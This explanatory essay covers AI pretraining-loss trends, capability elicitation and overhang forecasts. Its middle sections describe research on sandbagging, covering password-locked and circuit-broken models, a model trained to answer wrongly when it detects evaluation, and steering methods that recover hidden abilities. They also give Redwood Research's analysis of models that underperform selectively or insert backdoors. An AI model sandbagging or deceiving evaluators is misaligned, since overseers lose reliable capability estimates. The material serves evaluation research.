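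Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text of $N$ tokens, the tester takes the average of the negative natural logarithms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i .$$

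Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and a lower $L$ means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a log-perplexity of 0.92. Perplexity is $e^L$, or 2.5 in this example, as if the model were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens each time.

OpenAI measured its base models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The chart covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, up to GPT-6.2 Astra, and a further internal model. Pachocki gives approximate values for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the model that began producing many mathematical results. Figures for other models come from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who replied to Pachocki in December. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists Kaplan's figures. Microsoft then tested one of its own models on the same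 text, with OpenAI's permission. The last column of the table gives the constant probability that would produce each value.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI's model with many maths results | about 0.76 | 47% |

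These small differences multiply over a long text, as reliability does over a long task. On a typical passage of 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the actual text about three million times the probability that a model at 0.91 does, since $e^{0.15 \times 100} \approx 3.3$ million. This ratio doesn't convert into a success rate, because predicting somebody's exact code is different from writing code that works. But it does show that a modest change in the average can reflect a large change in how a model handles whole pages.

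*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the testing organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in the series. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, when the rate jumped to about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

AI that helps to improve AI is one possible cause of a jump, and ordinary human research being applied all at once is another. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied a backlog of human research and then used computing power it had already accumulated. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration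 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though he adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

### Open problems posed for more than a year

Pachocki reports that OpenAI had used open math problems as one test of its models for more than a year. When the company moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, he writes, the model "started producing groundbreaking results", and solutions to questions his colleagues had long thought about appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

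OpenAI gave its earlier models open problems for over a year, but the flow of results began with a change of model. This is evidence that the results didn't come simply from asking for the first time. Much of the early success with the Erdős problems did come from trying hundreds of neglected questions for the first time. If that fully explained OpenAI's results, the earlier models should have solved open problems at a similar rate when the company first posed them.

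Pachocki's evidence would be stronger if he had said how many problems OpenAI posed, how often each model tried them and whether the list stayed the same. Mathematicians at a company may well pose harder or better-chosen questions once they see that a model can answer some. The method and the budget may also have changed along with the model. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture came from a prompt that called for a long run with many agents. If OpenAI's 2025 models got a single short attempt at each problem, their failures are weak evidence of what they could have done in a long run with many agents.

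That proof also makes 0.76 look less like a sharp threshold. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, puts the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol in the same range as MAI-2 Base, which is at 0.819. So a model still well above 0.76 had already settled a question from the 1970s, and the later change was in how often such results came.

When a model starts solving problems more often, it can seem to have gained a new kind of ability. If a company has 300 open problems and its model has a 0.3% chance of solving each one, it can expect about one solution. At 5%, it can expect fifteen. Staff who had seen one surprising proof in a year would then see one every few weeks, even if the success rate had risen gradually over several models. The label "groundbreaking" can also hide gradual progress, because a result either earns it or doesn't. Partial results and proofs of lesser theorems by earlier models, if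 there were any, would show whether the improvement was gradual.

The larger uncertainty is what had changed in the model. In the newsletter article *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of events but doubts that it shows lower log-perplexity caused the jump in mathematics. Nearly everything about AI models improves with time, so any two measures of them will be correlated. The model at 0.76 presumably also had newer post-training than its predecessors.

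The two stages may also work together. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and a base model that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts provides about 50 times as many as one that succeeds in 0.01%. A better base model can therefore gain much more from the same training, and the final model may improve far more than the base model did. In that case, it would make little sense to credit the improvement to one stage alone.

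OpenAI could separate the explanations by testing an older model on the problems that its newest model solved, with the same harness, the same number of attempts and no access to the published solutions. The older models that failed the hypergraph problem had only four attempts each, and a serious test would need many more. The most informative test would also give the older base model the newer post-training, which only OpenAI could do.

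### Years when the loss hardly moved

The same chart supports an almost opposite reading, that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was larger. According to thezvi, GPT-5.2's base model scored little better than GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. Yet GPT-5.2 helped to solve Erdős problem 728, and GPT-4 could not do anything like that mathematics.

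Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. As IT之家 reports, he compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have practically the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than any of them but scores only 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet hardly differ in loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

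Pachocki does not dispute this. He says one of the measure's limits is that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without reducing its perplexity.

The effect of reasoning models also appears in the overall trend in scores. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of forum comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024. The change came from OpenAI's models and coincided with its first reasoning models, at a time when pretraining loss was nearly flat. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects this was the same improvement in reinforcement learning arriving later.

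One reason for the flat stretch is that OpenAI was using its computing power for things other than pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less computation for pretraining than GPT-4.5. Companies didn't have enough chips to keep making models a hundred times larger, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance.

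If the later stages only elicit what a base model already contains, as Pachocki's description implies, these figures suggest a very large overhang. A base model about as good as GPT-5.2's would have existed in 2023, and people would have needed almost three years to bring out what it could do. This conclusion depends on whether reinforcement learning reveals abilities or adds them, which is still disputed. It also assumes that two base models with the same loss have the same latent abilities.

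That assumption is doubtful, because log-perplexity is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose that one token in a hundred is a decision on which the rest of a solution depends. If a new model gives the right choice a probability of 90% where the old one gave it 10%, its log-perplexity falls by

$$0.01 \times \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 0.022,$$

which is no more than the average yearly fall before 2026. A model could become far better at solving problems while its loss barely moved. Zhang and colleagues found a similar concentration when they replaced about 4% of a base model's tokens with a trained model's choices and recovered most of the gain from training.

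### Doubts about the loss figures

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and computing, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi, who reports the concern, thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it used little held-out text. Since every model predicts the same text, an unlucky sample would affect them all in much the same way and wouldn't by itself bend the curve. But a small sample could contain too much of one kind of code, and if OpenAI began to train heavily on that kind in 2026, the loss would drop faster than the models were improving in general.

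The choice of code matters for the same reason. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on, and says he used OpenAI's codebase because the company relies on that measure most. Raschka says companies adjust the share of code in the training mix, among other things. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they considered it unfair to compare the models by loss on one fixed text, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. At their largest scale, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If data also accounts for much of the progress at large companies, a model's loss on any one text depends partly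 on how closely its training data resembled that text.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the results. thezvi worries that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer predictions per passage, but each is harder. A passage might be 250 tokens long with the old tokenizer and 230 with the new one. A model with a loss of 0.91 per token on the first would then predict the passage as well as one with a loss of 0.99 on the second, because both losses total about 228. An uncorrected change could hide real progress after GPT-4 and make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It would not explain the drop in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

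Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which removes the effect of token length by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. MAI-2 Base could be compared directly only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to its test text.

Even with perfect measurements, it would be unclear how much each improvement matters, because part of any text is unpredictable and nobody knows how much. That part sets a floor on a model's error, and Pachocki points out that small gains may mean more as models approach it. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed nearly half of the avoidable error if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

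## How evaluators test for abilities a model does not show

Companies have to decide whether to release a new model even if they can't predict what it will be able to do. Some developers have made if-then commitments, which are promises to take steps such as pausing training or improving security if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Developers rely on tests to tell whether a model has reached that level, but Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in a 2025 call for proposals that the tests might not be mature enough for this.

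If testers get a model to break into a well-defended server, they know the model can do it. If they fail, they know only that they did not bring out the ability with their methods and budget. Releasing the model is safe only if nobody else will do much better, and a failed test alone can't establish that.

### An elicitation effort, step by step

Before testing whether a model could help an attacker take over a company's server, evaluators have to decide what kind of attacker they mean. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power available to them. A teenager with a chat window would get very different results from the same model than an intelligence agency with a custom harness.

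The testers then measure a baseline, such as the model's score with a plain prompt and a command line, and run a small pilot study. The pilot can catch crude failures, such as a bug in the harness that cuts off long commands and may cause a capable model to score zero on every task. The institute's checklist includes finding and fixing such failures, making sure the model has suitable tools, and trying the prompting techniques that might help.

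Next, the testers try several methods and keep the best one. They need to choose it on one set of tasks and measure its success on another. Suppose they try 20 methods on 50 tasks, and every method has a 30% chance of success on each task. The best of the 20 will score about 42% on average through luck alone, but only about 30% on new tasks. An inflated score can persuade testers that they have found a good method and can stop looking, so it is not always the cautious mistake in a safety test.

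METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests a new model. METR first tries the model on a small development set to choose a harness and fix spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. Afterwards, METR checks whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

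Six runs per task are enough to estimate a model's average success rate over many tasks, but six failures on one task rule out only success rates above about 39%.

Finally, the testers report what they did, including what failed. The institute's researchers share negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the work. Outsiders need these results too, along with the effort behind them, because finding nothing in three months with five engineers is much stronger evidence than finding nothing in an afternoon. Open Philanthropy asked testers to document the model, harness, prompts and any further training, but it listed how to measure human effort as an open question. A useful report would also give the score at several budgets. If the score was still rising at the largest budget, the testers had not reached the model's limit.

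### Testing the methods on a hidden ability

Testers can interpret a failed search better if they know how often their methods find an ability that a model does have. Researchers have therefore trained models to hide an ability. This imitates sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test.

Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the approach in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). A password-locked model does a task well if the prompt contains a certain password and badly if it doesn't. Other researchers then try to recover the ability without the password. Because they know the score with the password, they can calculate how much of the ability a method recovers:

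$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{elicited}} - S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{password}} - S_{\text{locked}}}.$$

If a model scores 25% when locked and 85% with the password, a method that raises the locked score to 55% has closed half the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning reliably recovered the hidden abilities.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared more methods and added a stronger lock based on circuit-breaking, which trains a model to divert its internal processing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both kinds of locked model, but activation steering, which alters the numbers inside a model as it runs, did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the models with the stronger lock. Combining methods seemed to help, but the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

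The failure of steering turned out to depend on how the researchers had done it. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tried a different version. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. Le and colleagues recorded activations from the model in its locked and unlocked states. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction $v$, and the average position of the unlocked state along that direction gave them a target $t^*$. They then changed each activation $h$ at a few chosen layers to

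$$h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^* v.$$

The middle term removes the activation's current position along $v$, and the last term replaces it with the unlocked one.

Results from one small Qwen model show why the exact position matters. Its locked state was at $-28$ and its unlocked state at $+68$. When Le and colleagues moved the position gradually from one to the other, accuracy hardly changed at first, then rose steeply around $+31$. Setting the position to zero therefore recovered only 26% of the gap. Steering that pushes the activation in the right direction can also fail if it stops short of the threshold.

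The method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It matched fine-tuning without changing the weights or using correct answers. Adding random noise to the model, another proposed method, failed on all eleven. Le and colleagues also tested three of the locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*. They recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two Mistral models, but only 44% on one of Google's Gemma models.

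The method was less reliable in other tests. It recovered hidden programming ability from three models specialised in code, but its results on a general-purpose model were fragile. It failed on circuit-broken models because they divert their processing again after each edit.

The method also needs examples of the model behaving honestly. A tester who suspects sandbagging has no password and may not know when the model is being honest. Testers may be able to partly get around this, because a direction found with grade-school science questions also recovered withheld knowledge about hazardous subjects. But the model was withholding answers on both. If a model answered science questions honestly and hid only its dangerous knowledge, the science questions would give testers no withheld answers to compare with honest ones.

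### Hidden on purpose and not yet found

The main doubt about all three studies is whether an ability that researchers have hidden resembles one that nobody has found.

A hidden ability may be easier to recover than an undiscovered one, because it already works and the tester only has to get past the lock. An undiscovered ability may depend on a technique nobody has thought of, as step-by-step prompting once was, or on a harness nobody has built. Researchers who study locked models also know which ability to look for and what score to expect. In a real safety test, without that knowledge, a score of 55% could be the best the model can do or well below it.

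An ability may be harder to recover when a model's designers have trained it to conceal that ability. No one had trained PaLM to hide its skill at puzzles about liars, and changing the prompt was enough to reveal it. The circuit-broken models showed their programming ability only after fine-tuning.

In a more natural test, Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer wrongly whenever its prompt suggested, in varied wording, that it was being evaluated. The model got 85% of questions right without such a cue and 4% with one, and their method recovered about 99% of the difference. Random guessing on four-choice questions would score 25%, so the 4% suggested that the model knew the answers and was avoiding them. A model that aimed for 25% would be harder to catch. This model was also trained to underperform, so the test only partly shows whether the method would work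 on a model that underperforms without such training.

If a method can't recover an ability known to be in a locked model, it is a poor tool for finding unknown abilities. Success is weaker evidence that the method works, because it may still fail on an ability of a different kind.

### When a failed search puts a limit on risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains when testers can treat their best score as an upper limit on what the model can do. The paper's main example is a company that uses a model to write software and worries that the model will insert backdoors, hidden ways into a system. The company chooses a measure of harm, such as backdoors per month, and builds test tasks that resemble the real work. The company then gets the model to do as much damage as it can on those tasks and uses the result to estimate the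 most damage the model could do in real use.

An estimate of a model's abilities has to account for the risk that someone will get more out of the model than the testers did, and the risk that the model will behave differently in use than it did in the test.

For human attackers, the argument rests on labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model. If the team fails, the terrorists would probably fail too. This holds only while the model and the methods stay the same. If a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can work on better methods for years, and no team can match their combined effort.

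Testers often start with a helpful-only model, a version trained to carry out requests without refusing. To treat its best score as the upper limit of the model's abilities, they have to assume they have thought of every reason it might underperform. Redwood Research lists sandbagging, a reluctance to do harm that survives training, and a habit of doing only what a human would do. This list may be incomplete. PaLM underperformed because researchers had not asked it to write out its steps, a reason that isn't on the list.

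They also assume that training the model to be helpful removed most of these behaviours. That is plausible for general reluctance, which would show up in many training tasks, where training would act against it. It is less plausible for a model that underperforms on only a few important tasks, because those tasks may never come up in training.

The remaining assumption is that such selective sandbagging is unlikely. Testers can check whether the model can think of the strategy, whether its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and whether it does better on easy questions than on hard ones, as models normally do. Redwood Research judged that models of the time were barely capable of the necessary reasoning, but that judgement predates the models of 2026. Trends are weak evidence when scores often jump for other reasons. For an unusual skill, such as fooling a detector that reads the model's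 activations, nobody knows what score to expect.

If testers can't rule out selective sandbagging, they can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. They then no longer have to assume that sandbagging is unlikely, but they have to make three other assumptions.

Training has to include the tasks on which the model sandbags. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks and put five, chosen at random, in the training set. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that the training set leaves it out. A model trained on solutions written by people may also be able to tell that it did not write them, so it could imitate them well in training and still sandbag when it writes its own answers.

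The training signal also has to penalise underperformance. People who grade the model's work must be able to recognise poor effort, and people who write demonstrations must match the model's best work. They have an advantage because they can spend a week on a task that the model does in five minutes. But the model's best strategy may differ from a person's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to copy the humans might do worse than one that works in its own way.

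Finally, the training has to succeed, and a few examples may not be enough. Training may also fail to remove rare cases of holding back, because they hardly affect the average score. If a model holds back on one task in 200, its average falls by at most half a percentage point, but that task could be an important one. With reinforcement learning, a model could avoid ever trying its best strategy, so training would never reward it. Redwood Research suggests that people could propose strategies and check that the model carries them out, but somebody would still have to think of the right strategy, which is the original problem of elicitation.

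All three assumptions about fine-tuning have to hold. If the assumptions were independent and testers were 90% confident in each, they would be only about 73% confident that the limit is right. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question and thinks companies can use simplifying approximations for now, as long as they state and justify them.

### Models that outgrow the test

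Better elicitation doesn't help if the test is too easy. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time. To estimate it, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed.

The effect appeared the next month with Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, but the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test suite, so there was little evidence of where its ability ended. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

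On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with a larger range of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks are much longer and some are more open-ended. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

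These results are good evidence that the models are weaker at judgement than at programming when METR tests them. They are weaker evidence about what the models could do, because open-ended tasks are also the hardest for elicitation. A tester can sample a thousand programs from a model and run each one to see which work. METR's researchers would have to read a thousand test designs to pick the best one. Reinforcement learning is also difficult on such tasks because it needs a score for each attempt. The models may lack judgement, or nobody may have found a practical way to bring it out.

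### Allowing for better methods

Testers who expect to miss some of a model's abilities can leave a safety margin. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its testers get the model to complete 35%, which leaves a margin of 25 points. Harnesses raised scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks by 23 points in Poetiq's case and 37 in GPT-6 Astra's. The first gain would use up nearly all of that margin, and the second would exceed it. But gains on puzzles are a poor guide to gains in hacking, so a company that picks a margin today is largely guessing.

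A margin can also be a period of time. In its late-2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated trends in ability to extend its assessment to models that might follow over the next six months. The assessment holds only if no trend breaks. That assumption is significant because log-perplexity at OpenAI began to fall seven times as fast only a few months later.

According to the AI Security Institute, thorough elicitation can also serve as an inexpensive forecast, because the best result testers can get from today's model with a great deal of effort may indicate what later models will do routinely.

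Redwood Research proposes repeating the tests as better methods appear. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers, where the company can still restrict it. Once the weights are public, a new test can reveal a danger, but the company can't withdraw the model. Open Philanthropy also asks what kinds of advance should trigger a new test, a practical question that remains unanswered.

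In February 2026, Johan Land's system got up to 19 more points out of GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI had released the model in December 2025. A rule that required new tests after every major advance in harnesses would have caught the gain.

Such a rule would have missed the other case. Epoch AI found in March that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could solve the hypergraph problem. It ran the test only because another company's model had just solved it. To find such abilities, a developer would also have to retest its older models whenever another company's model did something new.

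## How large the overhang is and what it means for forecasts

A company needs some idea of how large the overhang usually is to set a safety margin or decide how often to retest its old models. Percentage points are a poor measure of its size because scores rise much more easily on some benchmarks than on others. A harness that adds 23 points on a puzzle benchmark may reveal more or less ability than a prompt that adds 15 points in mathematics.

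### The gap measured in training computation

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement that a method brings. If a plain model trained with computation $C$ scores $p(C)$, and the same model scores $p^*$ with the method, then

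$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}, \qquad \text{where } p(C') = p^*.$$

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Training it took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$, or 20 times as many, yet Toolformer outscored it on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. A model without tools would therefore have needed more than 20 times Toolformer's training computation to match it, so the gain is above 20. On translation, the tools didn't significantly improve performance, so the gain was about 1.

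Davidson and colleagues took their figures from published papers and ran no experiments. Most of the methods they surveyed had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and many had a gain above 20.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | 1 to over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Step-by-step prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
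| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that searches and tests its own code | over 10 on HumanEval | none | 80 times |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | none to over 3,900 | 0.31% | unchanged |

The last row shows a weakness of the unit, which gives a huge value wherever extra pretraining helps little. The figure of 3,900 probably reflects how little it helps a model to follow instructions. The unit is also undefined when a plain model of any size fails completely, as with an agent that operates laboratory equipment. Multiplying the gains of several methods can overstate their combined effect, since two methods may fix the same mistakes.

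Forecasters can convert the gain into time. If developers quadrupled training computation every year, a gain equivalent to 5 times the computation would match about 1.2 years of that growth, and a gain equivalent to 20 times would match about 2.2 years. But these figures describe gaps that people had already closed by 2023, not the gap that remains.

Reasoning models, which came later, fit the definition even less well. In the index scores that Jared Kaplan reported, o1 is ahead of GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had more pretraining and o1's pretraining loss is about the same as GPT-4o's. The reasoning training in o1 therefore seems to have improved performance more than the extra pretraining in GPT-4.5 did. That would make its compute-equivalent gain larger than the ratio of GPT-4.5's training computation to GPT-4o's, but OpenAI has not published that ratio. Reasoning training also takes much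 more computation than earlier methods. The methods of 2023 typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training, while xAI reportedly used about as much on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. If a method has a gain of 20 but doubles the total training computation, its net gain is 10.

### Has the reserve shrunk?

People who think a large overhang remains argue from history. When GPT-3 came out, nobody knew most of what it is now known to do. Companies have since put far more effort into building the next model than into exploring the last one. In 2020 nobody could have named step-by-step prompting as the missing method, so our inability to name one today is weak evidence that none exists. This is a fair argument that some overhang exists, but we can't infer its size from it.

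The opposing view is that reinforcement learning has already drawn out most of the easily reached abilities, so the overhang has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. Its proponents add that when current models fail, for example on a difficult bug in unfamiliar code, the cause often looks like weak reasoning, which no harness would fix. They accept that enormous inference budgets could produce results six to twelve months early, at a much higher price, and that models may be capable of more than they show on messy tasks whose goals are hard to check.

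One test of the two views is whether last year's best model, used as well as possible, could match this year's. Results on ARC-AGI-2 favour the second view. Within a month of Johan Land's record with GPT-5.2, a new Google model scored higher for about a fortieth of the cost, so using GPT-5.2 better gained only as much as a few weeks of progress in models. FrontierMath Erdős also suggests that the overhang is limited, at least at budgets of a few hundred dollars, since GPT-6 Astra never solved most of the conjectures.

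Other evidence from 2026 favours the first view. Astra had been through extensive reinforcement learning, yet a different harness still raised its ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points. Budgets have also grown. According to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. People who thought in 2025 that spending had little room to grow were wrong, though the heaviest users may be giving agents more tasks without using more computation on each.

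The two views may also be right about different years. The overhang grows when base models improve and shrinks when elicitation improves. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's base models hardly improved in pretraining loss while reinforcement learning brought out more and more of their abilities, so the overhang plausibly shrank in that period. Since February 2026 the loss has fallen much faster. Elicitation would have had to speed up too for the overhang to stay the same size, and there is no strong evidence on whether it has.

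The second camp proposes an upper limit on the overhang for messy tasks. It makes the pessimistic assumption that, with better elicitation, a model could do messy work as well as it does the checkable tasks it trained on. The overhang is then at most the gap between the model's current performance on the two kinds of task. In 2025 this limit was fairly reassuring, because models could not do very long tasks of either kind. It is less reassuring now that models complete checkable tasks that take people many hours.

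### What a trend line mixes together

Forecasters usually fit a curve to the best observed scores and extend it. Those scores rise both when models improve and when people use them better, and the curve doesn't separate the two. Suppose METR's time horizon doubles three times a year, twice because of better models and once because of better use. If the overhang then runs out, the horizon will grow 16-fold over the next two years instead of the 64-fold that the trend predicts.

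A sudden discovery distorts the forecast more. Suppose someone discovers a harness that quadruples the horizon in a quarter when better models alone would have added half a doubling. The horizon then doubles two and a half times in three months. Anyone who extended that rate for a year would predict an increase of about 1,000-fold, while better models alone would produce a fourfold increase. Gains from using existing models better can arrive this quickly because nobody has to wait for a training run.

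Overhang can also lead forecasters to expect abilities too late. If today's scores understate what models can do, one good method may be enough to bring out a dangerous level of ability that the trend puts two years away.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026 that much of the recent gain on METR's chart likely came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses, not from larger models. He points out that the chart can't settle this because it doesn't show how anyone achieved the improvements. His conclusion that the trend may not last follows only if such tools have little more to add, and the ARC-AGI-3 result came four months after he wrote.

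The same uncertainty affects the most influential forecast evidence of late 2026. On 5 November, METR reported that AI abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems that help with AI research. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.

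Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of these forecasts but warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

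Whether the faster rate will last depends partly on what caused it. If Anthropic was working through a backlog of ideas, as OpenAI was by one account, the rate should fall once the backlog is gone. If AI's help with research keeps improving, the rate should stay high or rise. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, but their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

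### Hours on the benchmark, minutes at the office

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam makes a different complaint about these forecasts. He compared benchmark horizons with figures from inside AI companies in November 2026. At the stricter standard of 80% success, models completed research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and broken tools.

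Estimates based on benchmarks are six to nine hours, which is 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. The original *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from Kokotajlo's group in which AI quickly takes over AI research, overestimated the real lengths by a factor of more than 100. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

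Part of the difference comes from who is being timed. METR timed skilled professionals who were new to the task, and someone who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A job that takes METR's testers three hours could then take 18 minutes at OpenAI. If the full factor of ten applies, the gaps shrink from factors of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. With a doubling every four months, the remaining gaps equal seven or eight months of progress. Naam mentions the factor of ten himself and still considers the remaining discrepancy large.

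The benchmark horizons are also imprecise. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR had conceded much of this point before Naam wrote. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explained that models tend to do better on automatically gradable tasks than on real work, because companies can use any task that can be graded automatically for reinforcement learning. The note also says that benchmark tasks and real work differ in how much background knowledge they need, how well defined they are and how messy they are. According to Naam, *AI 2027* had also warned that real-world horizons might be much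 shorter. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that most of METR's tasks rarely punish mistakes and never involve other agents. These points support Naam's advice not to read benchmark hours as hours of office work, and none of them disputes his numbers.

### Model, harness or workplace

Only some of the remaining gap would count as an overhang. If the models can't do the work with any feasible method, there is no hidden ability. If they lack documentation, tools or a second attempt, better elicitation could close the gap. If researchers write unclear requests, the problem is in the workplace, although a harness that lets the model ask for clarification might help there too.

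OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models efficiently. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also gives rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. Unclear requests and broken tools probably can't explain such wide differences, unless they are far more common in some kinds of work. The model's abilities, or its knowledge of the company's private code, must account for a good part of them.

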